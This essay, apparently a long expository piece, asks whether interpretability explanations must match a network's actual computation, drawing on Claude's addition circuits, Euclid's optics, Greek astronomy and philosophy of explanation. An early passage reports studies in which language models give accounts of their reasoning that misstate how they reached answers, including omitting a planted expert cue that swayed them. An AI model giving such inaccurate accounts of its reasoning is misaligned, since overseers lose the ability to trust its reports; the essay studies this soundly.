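# Must an interpretability explanation match a network's real computation, or is correct prediction enough?

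## What an interpretability explanation claims about a network

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks turn their inputs into outputs. Researchers pick out parts of a network and describe what those parts do, in words, diagrams or simple algorithms. Such a description usually predicts what the network will output and also gives an account of the steps that produce that output. The account can be wrong even when every prediction is correct.

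### Two accounts of one sum

For example, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examines addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model that Anthropic released in October 2024. The researchers asked it for 36+59, and it answered 95. When they asked how it got that answer, it gave the method children learn at school: add the ones to make 15, carry the 1, then add the tens to make 9.

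The researchers also traced the computation behind the answer and found parallel paths. One path estimated the sum. Parts of the network that respond to adding a number near 36 to a number near 60 fed a part that responds when the sum is near 92. Another path used only the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum ends in 5. Together these give 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5. This procedure shares one step with the school method, the memorised fact that 6 and 9 make a number ending in 5, but it never carries a 1. However, the tracing runs on a copy of Claude with some layers replaced by more readable parts, and the copy may work differently from the original.

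Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to training, in which Claude learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text but learned to add separately. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, measured a similar gap with multiple-choice questions. Each question came with a sentence reporting that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. In three models, the sentence raised the rate of picking that option by 64 to 68 percentage points. Yet in three of the four models tested, no more than 1.8 percent of the explanations attributed the answer to the expert. Eftekharizadeh points out that the computation that produces the explanation may still use the cue without naming it. The transcript would look the same either way, so finding out requires examining the model's internal computation.

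### The parts of a network

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a score for every possible next token. Its *weights* are numbers learned during training, and they stay the same whatever the input. Its *activations* are the numbers it calculates from a particular input. A *neuron* is a unit that adds up weighted inputs and passes the total through a simple nonlinear function.

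Neurons sit in *layers*, which the network applies one after another. In a transformer, the design behind most language models, a layer has two kinds of component. *Attention heads* move information between token positions, for instance from "36" and "59" to the "=" sign. Multilayer perceptrons, or MLPs, are banks of neurons that process the information at a single position. Both kinds read from the *residual stream*, a running list of numbers at each position, and both add their results to it. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, write the update as

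$$h^{l} = h^{l-1} + a^{l} + m^{l}$$

where $h^{l}$ is the stream after layer $l$, $a^{l}$ is what the attention heads add and $m^{l}$ is what the MLP adds. Since everything goes into one sum, a late layer can use what a much earlier layer wrote.

A *feature* is a property of the input that researchers take a network to represent, such as "ends in 6". Sometimes a single neuron represents it. More often researchers look for a direction in the activations, meaning a pattern across many neurons, because they think a single neuron tends to mix unrelated concepts. Looking for directions may be unnecessary for addition, since *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports ones-digit and tens-digit features in individual neurons of Meta's open model Llama 3.1 8B. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, complain that the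 field uses "feature" both for the property and for the neuron or direction that represents it. The two uses raise different questions, since one can ask what property a network represents without asking which neuron or direction represents it.

A *circuit* is the set of components in a network, and the connections between them, that researchers think is responsible for a particular behaviour. The route from "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" to "the sum ends in 5" would be part of Claude's circuit for addition.

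Researchers use two operations to test claims about features and circuits. *Ablation* replaces a component's activity with zero, an average or a value from another input, to see what depends on it. *Patching* copies an activation from a run on one input into a run on another. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, illustrate patching with capitals. A researcher runs the network on "The capital of France is" and stores the activations, then runs it on "The capital of Germany is" but overwrites one component's activation with its stored value. If the output moves from Berlin towards Paris, that component holds information about the country, and the network uses that information.

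### What "real computation" can mean

People can know every operation a neural network performs and still argue about what it really computes. Anyone who has the weights can recalculate every activation for any input, which no neuroscientist can do for a brain. But Millière and Buckner observe that one could in principle write a whole language model as a single enormous function, which would get every output right and include every operation, yet be useless for explaining why the network answered as it did. Anthropic acknowledges that its own models' learned strategies lie in billions of computations per word and are inscrutable to their developers.

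People therefore agree on the arithmetic but disagree about how to describe it at a higher level, such as which activations count as "the sum is near 92" and which stretch of multiplication and addition counts as one step. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) argues that without such interpretation there is almost nothing to report, because one could only point to the lists of numbers as the representations and to the whole run from input to output as the algorithm.

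The standard vocabulary for this comes from the neuroscientist David Marr, who described information-processing systems at three levels. The University of Edinburgh's *Marr's Levels of Analysis* illustrates them with a cash register. The computational level is what the machine does, which is addition. The algorithmic level is the procedure it follows, which is to add the least significant digits first and carry if the sum exceeds 9. The implementation level is the wires and transistors. Claude's reply and the traced paths agree at the computational level but differ at the algorithmic one. Millière and Buckner also place mechanistic interpretability at the algorithmic level. In *Vision* (1982), Marr did not treat the levels as fully independent, since the choice of algorithm depends partly on the hardware. According to *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025), the line between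 algorithm and implementation is even less clear in neural networks.

A network may also have more than one good algorithmic description. For the language models GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, Kantamneni and Tegmark describe addition as the rotation of number representations, like the hands of a clock. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied the same two models among others and describe a "bag of heuristics", many neurons that each recognise a numerical pattern and push the answer towards numbers that fit it. Williams and colleagues doubt that a network has one true decomposition, and think researchers should judge a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention for the purpose at hand. That is reasonable, but it does not make every description acceptable. A coarse account and a fine one can both be correct, but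 not if they imply different results from the same intervention.

### Four ties between a description and a network

The weakest tie between a description and a network is *sameness of outputs*, meaning that both give the same answers over some range of inputs. Carrying and the parallel paths both pass this test on 36+59, as would a printed table of all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, Olah (2025) compares this to sorting, where many different algorithms put the same list in the same order. Outputs also give some information about the procedure, mostly through mistakes. In Kantamneni and Tegmark's test, GPT-J got only 80.5 percent of those 10,000 sums right, so a description in which it always adds correctly is wrong about nearly a fifth of them.

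A description is tied more closely to the network if it also predicts how the network responds to interventions. In *Circuit Tracing*, the companion paper on method, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) tested this on Claude's sum by pushing features to the negative of their normal values. When they suppressed "ends in 6", the last-digit path collapsed, the rough-size path stayed mostly intact and the output became 98, as if the network had added 9 to 9. Suppressing "ends in 9" gave 91, although the same reasoning would predict 92, and they warn against reading much into such numbers. The 98 also doesn't separate the two accounts, because carrying would give the same output if the 6 in 36 became a 9. Better evidence against carrying is that each path kept working when the other was disrupted, since carrying makes the tens digit depend on the ones.

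A sharper test would overwrite only the last-digit path, so that it holds the result for 6+0 instead of 6+9. A network that carries would lose the carried 1 and output 86, while a network with separate paths would still have a rough size near 92 and output 96. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) describes an experiment of this type on language models. The experiment changed the units-digit circuit in cases where the new digit should produce a carry, then checked whether the tens digit went up. The results suggest that the circuits for different digits work largely independently and that some separate mechanism handles carries. This is evidence against a units circuit that does its own carrying, but the network may still carry by other means.

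A still closer match is one in the *intermediate steps*. The values in the description have to appear inside the network, in the right order, and the network has to use them. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which month comes six months after August. A network could reach February by moving six places round a circle of twelve months, or by treating August as 8, adding 6 to make 14, and converting 14 into February. Llama computed the 14 as an intermediate step, even though it represents the months in a circle when it reads them. When the researchers patched activations from the month question into an ordinary addition prompt, the output tended to be 14. Across such patches, the model gave the expected sum, or that sum plus 100, in over 60 percent of cases, and it never output a month.

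Finding a value inside a network does not show that the network uses it. Researchers often train a small classifier, called a probe, to read a property off the activations, and the probe can succeed even if the network never uses that property. Millière and Buckner compare this to throwing block letters into a pond. With good enough instruments, one could recover the word from the ripples, but nobody would conclude that the pond represents it. Researchers therefore also test intermediate steps with interventions, which is a stricter test because the description must get those steps right as well as the final answer.

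The last tie is *derivation from the weights*. Instead of trying the description on sample inputs, one argues from the network's construction that it must hold. Ameisen and colleagues give a short argument of this sort about addition. Suppose a feature becomes active when its total input is positive, and each of the two numbers makes its own separate contribution to that total. Write $p(a,b)$ for the total on the sum $a+b$. Then

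$$p(1,4) + p(2,3) = p(1,3) + p(2,4)$$

because the same four contributions appear on both sides. A feature for "the sum is 5" should be active on 1+4 and 2+3, which makes the left side positive. At least one term on the right must then be positive too, so the feature also fires on 1+3 or on 2+4, where the sum is not 5. A general feature for a sum therefore cannot arise in one step, and the network needs something in between, such as the lookup from "6 and 9" to "ends in 5". No experiment on particular sums could show this for all of them.

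Most derivations from weights are harder. Ameisen and colleagues also read the connections between addition features off the weights of their replacement model for Claude, but they had to use only features active on at least 10 of the 10,000 sums, because the weights also contain strong connections between features that are never active together. Olah adds that a layer can compute the same function with different weights. For example, one can reorder its neurons, or scale up a neuron's input weights and scale down its output weights to compensate.

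### Two meanings of "faithful"

The word "faithfulness" covers both weak and strong ties in this literature. A *faithfulness score* is a number for how well a circuit reproduces the full model's outputs when researchers ablate everything outside it. Nikankin and colleagues define it as

$$F(c) = \frac{NL(c) - NL(\emptyset)}{NL(M) - NL(\emptyset)}$$

$NL$ is the network's score for the correct answer divided by its highest score for any token. The faithfulness score compares $NL$ with only the circuit $c$ intact, with the whole model $M$ intact, and with every component replaced by its average ($\emptyset$). If $NL$ were 0.5 with the averages alone, 0.98 with the circuit and 1 with the full model, the faithfulness score would be (0.98 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or 0.96. The arithmetic circuit that Nikankin and colleagues found in Llama3-8B also has an average score of 0.96.

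A score of 0.96 shows that the circuit contains nearly everything the model needs for these sums, but not whether the circuit carries digits, adds by rotation, as on a clock face, or applies heuristics. To argue for heuristics, Nikankin and colleagues had to examine individual neurons, including one that activates on subtractions with a result between 150 and 180.

*Mechanistic faithfulness* is a stronger property than matching a network's outputs, because it requires reaching them by the same steps as the network. Ameisen and colleagues test for it by making the same change to the network and its replacement and comparing the downstream effects. Olah worries that two mechanisms can agree on all the usual inputs but give different outputs off distribution, that is, on inputs unlike those used for fitting or testing.

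Euclid's theory of vision predicts most appearances correctly by assuming that rays leave the eye, although no such rays exist. If a description of a neural network predicted the network's behavior equally well, would it explain the network? Or does an explanation also need correspondence, meaning that its parts and steps match the network's own?

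## What Euclid's visual rays predict, and which predictions need real rays

Euclid, who worked in Alexandria around 300 BC, wrote the *Optics* as a geometry of how things look. He derives 58 propositions from seven postulates. Most of the propositions describe how objects appear to an eye at a given point. Many need only straight lines that meet at the eye, but a few need separate rays with gaps between them. Later writers rejected the gaps long before they gave up the idea of visual rays.

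### The seven postulates

As Schetnikov (2019), in *Euclid. Optics*, translates them, the postulates come to this:

1. Straight lines go out from the eye and spread apart over a great distance.
2. These visual rays form a cone, with its tip in the eye and its base at the edges of what a person is looking at.
3. People see the things that rays fall on and don't see the things that rays miss.
4. Things that take up a larger angle at the eye look larger, things that take up a smaller angle look smaller, and things that take up equal angles look equal.
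5. Things on higher rays look higher, and things on lower rays look lower.
6. Things on rays further to the left look further left, and things on rays further to the right look further right.
7. Things that take up more angles look more distinct.

The word "more" in the seventh postulate refers to number. Euclid uses a different Greek word in the fourth postulate, where he means a larger angle. Schetnikov concludes that the seventh postulate is about the number of separate rays, each a small angle from its neighbours. The first postulate probably mentioned these gaps too, but its last words make no sense in the surviving manuscripts. In *Sulla prima «definizione» dell'Ottica di Euclide*, Medaglia and Russo offer three possible corrections, all referring to the angles between rays.

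### Geometry that works in either direction

In Proposition 8, Euclid proves that apparent size does not shrink in proportion to distance. Suppose a post one unit high stands with its foot level with the eye. At a distance of 1 it takes up an angle of 45 degrees, and at a distance of 2 about 26.6 degrees. Doubling the distance shrinks the angle by a factor of only 1.69.

To see why, imagine both posts standing at once. The line from the eye to the top of the far post crosses the near post exactly halfway up, so the lower half of the near post takes up the same 26.6 degrees as the whole far post. If the upper half took up as much again, the ratio would be 2. But the upper half is farther from the eye and at more of a slant to it, so it adds only 18.4 degrees. Euclid proves the general case by comparing triangles with slices of a circle. *From Thales to Euclid*, the first volume of Thomas Heath's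 history of Greek mathematics (1921), gives a modern equivalent. For two angles $\alpha < \beta$, both smaller than a right angle,

$$\frac{\tan\alpha}{\tan\beta} < \frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

For the two posts, the left side is 0.5 and the right side is 0.59. The difference nearly disappears when the angles are small. A post a tenth as high would give a ratio of 1.995, so simple proportion works well for anything far away.

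Other, less obvious propositions are just as sound. Euclid proves that one eye sees less than half of a ball's surface, and that it sees even less as it moves closer, although the ball looks bigger. For a ball of radius 1, the eye sees 45 percent of the surface from 10 units from the centre, and 25 percent from 2 units from the centre.

Propositions 18 to 21 show how to use similar triangles to find a height from its shadow, a height from a mirror on the ground, a depth, and a length seen from a distance. In the mirror method, an observer finds the spot in the mirror where the top of a tower appears. If the observer's eye is 1.5 metres up, and the spot is 1 metre from the observer and 12 metres from the tower, the tower is 18 metres high.

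These predictions are the same whichever way anything travels along the lines. Two lines form the same angle whether something moves out from the eye or in towards it. An obstacle blocks a straight path both ways, and a mirror reflects at equal angles both ways. Euclid uses both directions. In Schetnikov's translation, the shadow method follows a ray of sunlight past the top of the object and into the eye, while the mirror method follows a ray from the eye to the mirror and up to the top of the object. Heath notes that the direction makes no geometrical difference. William Whewell, the nineteenth-century historian of science, thought the mistake did little harm because the mathematical conclusions are the same either way.

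The theory that rays leave the eye and the theory that light enters it predict the same apparent sizes for every arrangement of objects, so Euclid could not have found out which was right by measuring apparent size.

The geometry requires all the lines to meet at the eye, because a cone of rays with its tip at the object would have nothing to do with what the viewer sees. Medaglia and Russo credit the historian Albert Lejeune with being the first to understand this. The geometry does not depend on which direction the rays travel.

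### Results that depend on gaps between the rays

In Proposition 1, Euclid argues that people never see the whole of anything at once. The rays spread apart as they travel, so some parts of the object lie between them, and by the third postulate those parts are invisible. He adds that objects seem whole because the rays move across them quickly. Because of the same gaps, more rays fall on a near object than on a distant one of the same size, and Proposition 2 uses this to explain why the near one looks sharper.

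Proposition 3 states that every visible thing has a distance at which it vanishes, because it then fits between two rays. Euclid never gives a size for the gap, but an invented one shows how the prediction works. If neighbouring rays are an angle $\delta$ apart, an object of width $w$ can fit between them once its distance exceeds

$$d = \frac{w}{2\tan(\delta/2)}$$

If neighbouring rays are 0.1 degrees apart, a bead 1 centimetre wide can disappear at about 5.7 metres. At any shorter distance, at least one ray must hit it. A ball 10 centimetres wide would stay visible until about 57 metres.

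Euclid's proof has two weak points. He places the distant object in a gap between rays, but an object directly on a ray would stay visible at any distance. And if the rays move fast enough to fill in the missing parts of a nearby object, they should also pass over a distant one.

Proposition 9 applies the vanishing distance to shapes. From far enough away, the tips of a rectangle's corners fall between the rays and can't be seen, so the rectangle looks round. This explains why square towers can look round from a distance, an example ancient writers on optics often used.

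The best-known case is a dropped needle, which someone searching the floor often fails to see even though it is in plain view. The explanation is that the needle lies between two rays until the person's gaze moves. The example comes from the preface to an edition of the *Optics* by Theon of Alexandria, who worked around AD 350, and the preface attributes it to Euclid's own teaching. Medaglia and Russo point out that gaps alone can't explain it, because if the rays were evenly spaced, the needle could lie between them just as easily when the person looked straight at it. For the explanation to work, the rays must be closer together in the middle of the cone. Euclid doesn't use that assumption in any proposition, although he never assumes equal spacing either.

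These results no longer follow if we simply reverse the direction of the rays, because light leaves every point of a lit surface and nothing about its path to the eye creates regular gaps. A modern account has to put the gaps somewhere else, and Medaglia and Russo suggest the back of the eye. When extended through the pupil to the retina, Euclid's separate rays correspond to the separate light-sensitive elements there. An object whose image covers more of these elements sends the brain more information, which is close to what the seventh postulate requires. The elements are also most tightly packed at the centre of the retina, where the needle's image falls when someone looks straight at it.

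So the gap predictions need something in the eye that is divided into parts, but nothing has to leave the eye. Heath went too far in treating them simply as inferences from a false hypothesis. But Euclid's version also makes wrong predictions. Every star except the sun takes up less than a tenth of an arcsecond, or one 36,000th of a degree, so any gap wide enough to hide a bead across a room would hide nearly all of them. People see stars because they are bright, and Euclid's seven postulates don't include brightness.

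### From visual rays to light

Ptolemy, the second-century AD astronomer, kept Euclid's idea that rays leave the eye but insisted that they form a continuous cone. He also made apparent size depend on perceived distance as well as angle. This improves on Euclid's fourth postulate, because a friend who walks from two metres away to four does not seem to shrink to half the height. But without gaps between the rays, Ptolemy lost Euclid's simple explanation of why distant things lose detail. Medaglia and Russo think a continuous theory can't easily replace that explanation.

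Ibn al-Haytham, a mathematician born in Basra around 965, described how mathematicians disagreed about visual rays. *Ibn al-Haytham (d. ca. 432/1040) on Vision* (Hogendijk and Sabra, 2024) reprints the passage in Abdelhamid Sabra's translation. The mathematicians agreed that vision uses straight lines in a cone with its tip in the eye, so they could all use the same diagrams. But some thought the cone was one solid body, and others thought it consisted of thin bodies with gaps between them. Some thought a single ray shot out and swept over the object too fast for anyone to notice. Still others thought the eye gave off a power, or that it changed the air into a ray by touching it.

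His own argument against the rays starts from the premise that whatever leaves the eye either is a body or isn't. If it is a body, then each time someone looks up at the stars, the eye sends out enough matter to fill the space between earth and sky yet loses nothing, which is absurd. If it isn't a body, it can't sense anything, because only living bodies have sensation.

A defender of the rays could reply that they don't sense the object but only carry something back to the eye. Ibn al-Haytham answers that air and other transparent materials already carry light and colour from the object to any eye that faces it, whether or not the eye sends anything out. The rays are then unnecessary, and he holds that nobody should suppose something exists without a reason. This second argument is more persuasive, but it works only if light travels from objects to the eye. He had separate evidence for that.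 He tested whether light travels in straight lines, even using the faint light before sunrise, and he observed that looking at the sun hurts, so light must act on the eye.

He then explains why the mathematicians succeeded with a false theory. In their proofs, he writes, they had used only "imaginary lines which they call 'lines of the ray.'" He agrees with those who took the lines to be imaginary and disagrees with those who thought that something left the eye. In his own theory, the lines are more than a convenience, because the eye perceives an object only through light that arrives along them. He concludes that the mathematicians and the natural philosophers, who believed that something comes from the object to the eye, were both right, and that neither theory is complete without the other.

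The new account raised a problem that Euclid never had. If every point of an apple sends light in all directions, every part of the eye's surface receives light from every visible point, and the apple should look blurred. Ibn al-Haytham proposed that only light striking the eye at right angles contributes to vision, which leaves one ray for each point. Johannes Kepler found a better answer in 1604, when he worked out how the lens of the eye focuses light into an image on the retina.

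The account based on light also predicts what happens when someone changes the conditions of seeing. Euclid's postulates never mention light, so the third, taken literally, implies that a table is as visible in a sealed cellar as it is at noon. The postulates don't mention focusing either, so they don't explain why spectacles help. Ibn al-Haytham's theory explains the dark cellar, and Kepler's explains the spectacles. These predictions about interventions require the light and the lens to be real, whereas calculating the height of a tower doesn't require real visual rays.

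### Whether Euclid believed in the rays

*Saving the phenomena* means giving a model that yields the right observations, without claiming that its parts exist. Russo, who wrote the second half of his article with Medaglia, reads the *Optics* in roughly this way. He compares the visual rays to the lines in Euclid's *Elements* and to wave functions in quantum mechanics. Nobody can observe such things directly, so in his view we can ask only whether the theory as a whole fits what people see, not whether a single postulate about them is true. He adds that Euclid was modelling visual perception and never discusses which way light travels. Critics who called the rays false therefore mistook the *Optics* for a theory of light.

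This defends the theory's usefulness well, but it is weaker as evidence about what Euclid believed. Russo himself thinks anatomy may have suggested the gaps between rays. Herophilus, probably a contemporary of Euclid in Alexandria, described the optic nerve and named the retina for its likeness to a spider's web. If Euclid chose separate rays because he knew the retina was made of separate parts, he wanted at least one feature of his model to match the eye. But no surviving text shows that he took the idea from Herophilus.

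Other historians take the rays to be physical. Heath thought Euclid shared Plato's view that people see by means of rays that leave their eyes and strike objects. Schetnikov traces the gaps between rays to Empedocles, who imagined fire passing out through pores in the eye, and suggests that Democritus may have been the first to turn such ideas into geometrical proofs. He describes an "atom of vision" that flies out along a ray, explores space and returns. The evidence is strongest in the opening propositions, where Euclid has the rays move quickly across an object and uses a different word for them than he does later. But Schetnikov thinks the remark about quick movement comes from an older work and was unimportant to Euclid, and Russo thinks it refers to eye movements.

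In *Does Euclid's Optics Correct False Appearances?*, Webster doubts that the *Optics* has a single purpose. Many ancient and modern scholars have thought that Euclid wrote it to explain illusions, such as square towers that look round. Webster replies that Propositions 18 to 21 show how to measure things and correct no illusion. In Proposition 1, Euclid argues that nobody sees a whole object and then has to explain why nobody notices. Webster concludes that the book draws on several earlier traditions and often includes a problem simply because geometry applies to it.

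Proposition 35 is the most awkward case for the idea that Euclid meant only to save the phenomena. In it, he explains why a circle keeps looking circular to an eye anywhere on a dome that rests on the circle's edge. From any such point, every diameter takes up a right angle, so by the fourth postulate all the diameters look equal. But unless the eye is at the top of the dome, some lines across the nearer side of the circle take up more than a right angle, and the outline doesn't look round. Webster, following the historian Wilbur Knorr, regards the circular appearance as a product of Euclid's geometry. Euclid was explaining something that people do not see, and his mistake doesn't depend on whether the rays are real.

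## What an explanation needs beyond correct predictions

The phrase "saving the phenomena" comes from Greek astronomy. Seen from the earth, a planet usually drifts one way against the stars, but now and then it stops and moves backwards for a while before going on. Simplicius, a sixth-century AD commentator on Aristotle, reports that Plato asked mathematicians which combination of steady circular motions would save, or account for, these appearances. The French physicist Pierre Duhem, in *To Save the Phenomena* (1908), traces the report back through Sosigenes, Eudemus and Eudoxus to Plato. But Simplicius wrote about 900 years after Plato, and Gardner, in *Realism and Instrumentalism in Pre-Newtonian Astronomy*, is unsure whether the story is reliable.

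Astronomers later found that different arrangements of circles could give the same positions. In one arrangement, the sun travels round a circle whose centre lies to one side of the earth. In another, it travels round a small circle whose centre circles the earth. If $\mathbf{r}(t)$ is a long arrow that turns steadily and $\mathbf{e}$ is a short arrow with a fixed direction, then the sun's position measured from the earth is $\mathbf{e}+\mathbf{r}(t)$ in the first arrangement and $\mathbf{r}(t)+\mathbf{e}$ in the second, which is the same place at every moment. Ptolemy called the two interchangeable and chose the first because it needs only one motion. Gardner thinks this makes sense only if Ptolemy meant either arrangement only as a description of the angles at which people see the sun.

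Ptolemy's theory of the moon is harder to read that way. It predicts the moon's position well but gets its apparent size wrong. It implies that the moon's distance varies between about 33 and 64 times the earth's radius, so the moon should look nearly twice as wide at its nearest as at its farthest, and it doesn't. Yet Ptolemy used these distances to work out how far away the sun is, so he seems to have taken them literally.

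The best-known statement that astronomers' theories need only fit the observations appeared in 1543, in an unsigned note to the reader at the front of Copernicus's book on the motion of the earth. Andreas Osiander, a Lutheran theologian who oversaw the last stage of printing, added the note. He wrote that an astronomer has no sure way of learning why the heavenly bodies move as they do, and so will use "whatever suppositions enable the motions to be computed correctly" (translated in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Andreas Osiander*). According to Linda Hall Library's *Andreas Osiander* (2016), this was the usual view among astronomers, but it misrepresented Copernicus, who believed that the earth really moves. Readers could easily take the note for Copernicus's own until Johannes Kepler identified Osiander as the author some fifty years later.

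People often call Osiander an instrumentalist, someone who regards theories as tools for prediction rather than claims about the world. *Osiandrova epistemologija astronomije* disputes the label. Osiander thought that observers on Earth could not find out which astronomical hypothesis was true, but he did not extend this view to science in general.

Duhem went further and claimed that the leading Greek astronomers treated their circles as mathematical fictions. Geoffrey Lloyd tested this reading in *Saving the appearances* (1978) and rejected most of it. Ragep (1990), in *Duhem, the Arabs, and the History of Cosmology*, highlights three of Lloyd's objections. First, Greek astronomers took their starting principles from physics, as Geminus, whom Duhem himself cited, stated outright. Second, Ptolemy turned his circles into solid bodies in a later work, the *Planetary Hypotheses*. Third, Proclus,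 the fifth-century philosopher whom Duhem compared to John Stuart Mill, generally argued as a realist, meaning he thought that a good theory describes things that exist.

Ragep adds that Duhem had conceded much of this by 1914. By then Duhem had read the *Planetary Hypotheses* and noticed that if Plato had wanted only good predictions, he would have had no reason to insist on circles. Greek astronomers could use a model without deciding whether its circles existed, but few thought astronomy should stop there. The twelfth-century philosopher Averroes likewise complained, in a passage Gardner quotes, that the astronomy of his time "fits calculation but does not agree with what is."

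### Accepting a theory without believing all of it

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen revived the idea in *The Scientific Image* (1980) under the name *constructive empiricism*. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructive Empiricism* explains, he holds that science aims at theories that are *empirically adequate*, meaning that everything they imply about observable things is true. Accepting a theory means believing that it is empirically adequate and committing to work with it. It doesn't require believing that the theory's electrons or epicycles exist.

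This standard is strict, because an empirically adequate theory has to fit every observable event that ever happens, including those nobody watches. Van Fraassen also reads theories literally, so a theory of electrons is false if electrons don't exist. He only denies that science has to settle whether they do. For instance, a realist would see Robert Millikan's measurement of the electron's charge as a discovery about electrons. Van Fraassen describes it as filling in a number the theory had left blank, so that the theory could go on to fit what people observe.

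For van Fraassen, an explanation is an answer to a why-question, and context determines what the question means. "Why did Claude answer 95?" could mean "why 95 and not 94?" or "why did it answer at all when it could have asked for more detail?" Context also determines what kind of fact is relevant, such as the steps of the computation or the examples in the training data. Because explanation depends on what people want to know, he regards a theory's power to explain as a reason to use it and not as evidence that it is true.

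### The flagpole and the shadow

In 1948 Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim proposed that scientists explain an event by deducing it from laws of nature together with particular facts. On this view, an explanation is a prediction that one could have made beforehand. Philosophers soon found cases in which the deduction is correct and explains nothing. The most famous, usually credited to Sylvain Bromberger, concerns a flagpole. If the pole has height $h$ and the sun stands at an angle $\theta$ above the horizon, the shadow has length

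$$s = \frac{h}{\tan\theta}$$

When the sun is 30 degrees above the horizon, a 10-metre pole casts a shadow 17.3 metres long. The pole's height, the sun's position and the fact that light travels in straight lines explain the shadow's length. One can also calculate a pole's height from its shadow, as Euclid does in Proposition 18 of the *Optics*. This is a good way to measure the pole, but it doesn't explain why the pole is 10 metres high.

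Van Fraassen replied with a story in which the shadow does seem to explain the height. A visitor to a country house asks why its tower has to cast such a long shadow. He eventually learns that the owner had killed a woman he loved, and built the tower just high enough that at every sunset its shadow would reach the terrace where he had first declared his love. In this story, the shadow is a relevant answer to the question of why the tower is that high. Van Fraassen concludes that the usual direction of explanation comes from our usual interests and not from the facts alone.

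The story doesn't quite show this. The owner's plan explains the height, and he had the plan before there was any shadow. If clouds had hidden the sun every evening after the builders left, the tower would be just as high. Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon raised a more general difficulty in 1987. If context alone decides what is relevant, then when someone who cares only about astrology asks why John F. Kennedy died on 22 November 1963, the positions of the planets will count as an explanation. So something about the world has to limit which answers count, even if context can select the question.

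### Asking what would have happened

James Woodward proposed such a limit in *Making Things Happen* (2003). In his view, an explanation has to show how the thing explained would have been different if other things had been different. He makes this precise with *interventions*, changes to one thing that can affect a second thing only through the first. Sawing two metres off the flagpole shortens the shadow to 13.9 metres, but shortening the shadow by shining a lamp on its far end leaves the pole unchanged. The height therefore helps explain the shadow, but not the reverse, even though the same formula can be used to calculate either length from the other.

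Van Fraassen distrusts claims about what would have happened, because their truth depends on what the speaker holds fixed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives his example of a fuse that leads to a barrel of gunpowder. If Tom lit the fuse while it was connected, the barrel would explode. But Tom is so careful that he would disconnect the fuse before lighting it, and then the barrel wouldn't explode. Woodward's definition of an intervention removes much of this ambiguity. An intervention lights the fuse without changing its connection to the barrel, so the barrel explodes. People still choose which question to ask, but the facts then determine the answer.

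Woodward's test allows for degrees, since one account can answer more what-if questions than another. It also doesn't require knowing a system's parts. A driver who knows that pressing the accelerator harder makes the car go faster can explain a change in speed without knowing what is under the bonnet.

### Matching the parts of a mechanism

David Kaplan and Carl Craver set a stricter standard for neuroscience in *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience* (2011). They argue that a model explains a phenomenon only if its variables correspond to parts, activities or properties of the mechanism that produces it, and if the mathematical relations between the variables correspond to causal relations between those parts. Williams and colleagues note that philosophers contrast such models with merely descriptive ones, which don't aim to capture a system's causal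 structure.

One of Kaplan and Craver's examples is a model of finger movements that Hermann Haken, Scott Kelso and Herbert Bunz published in 1985. People can wag their two index fingers in mirror image, or they can alternate, so that one finger moves inwards while the other moves outwards. When they alternate and gradually speed up, they suddenly slip into the mirror-image pattern. The model describes this with a single variable $\phi$, which measures how far one finger is ahead of the other in its cycle:

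$$\frac{d\phi}{dt} = -a\sin\phi - 2b\sin 2\phi$$

The fingers mirror each other when $\phi = 0$ and alternate when $\phi = \pi$. Near $\pi$, a small disturbance grows at the rate $a - 4b$, so alternation is stable only while $b$ is more than a quarter of $a$. The model assumes that $b/a$ falls as the fingers speed up. Once it drops below a quarter, alternation becomes unstable and the fingers switch to mirror-image movement. The prediction is correct, but $a$ and $b$ don't stand for any nerve, muscle or signal. Kaplan and Craver conclude that the model describes the switch without explaining it.

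The model does explain something by Woodward's test, because it predicts what would happen if the person moved faster or slower. But it can't predict what would happen if a surgeon cut the fibres between the two halves of the brain. Kaplan and Craver's requirement makes most sense for questions like this one, where someone wants to change a part.

Critics have replied that some explanations work because they leave out the parts. Mazviita Chirimuuta (2014) uses the example of normalisation, in which a neuron's response equals its own input divided by the combined activity of its neighbours. Many brain areas do this by different biological means. Chirimuuta argues that we can explain why normalisation is so common by showing that it encodes information efficiently, whichever mechanism carries it out. Defenders of the requirement can answer that she has explained why brains normalise, while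 a mechanism explains how a particular brain does it. That seems right, but it means the requirement applies only to explanations of how a system does something.

Robert Batterman and Collin Rice (2014) object that good models often deliberately omit or distort most of a system. Kaplan and Craver never asked for a complete match, so omissions alone don't refute them, though whether a deliberate distortion can explain is a separate question. But they give no exact rule for how much of a model has to correspond to the system, and it isn't always clear what counts as a part. Williams and colleagues observe that much of this debate depends on how broadly people define "mechanism". In a neural network, a direction across thousands of neurons is a less obvious part than a single neuron, and a researcher who may use any direction will find it easier to make a model correspond.

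### Euclid's rays by each standard

Hempel and Oppenheim required an explanation's premises to be true. Most of Euclid's theorems would meet their standard if his postulates were true, but no rays leave the eye. Van Fraassen wouldn't require belief in the rays, but he would still have to reject the *Optics* as a complete theory of vision. It isn't empirically adequate, because it implies that people can see in a sealed cellar and that nearly all the stars are invisible. A smaller theory, limited to the apparent sizes of well-lit objects, would fit observations much better, and one could accept it without deciding what Euclid's lines are.

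Euclid's theory does better on Woodward's test. The *Optics* correctly predicts how the angle that a post takes up would change if the post were taller or the viewer stood further back, and those relations hold whether or not the rays are real. But the theory fails the test for other interventions, such as putting out the lamp.

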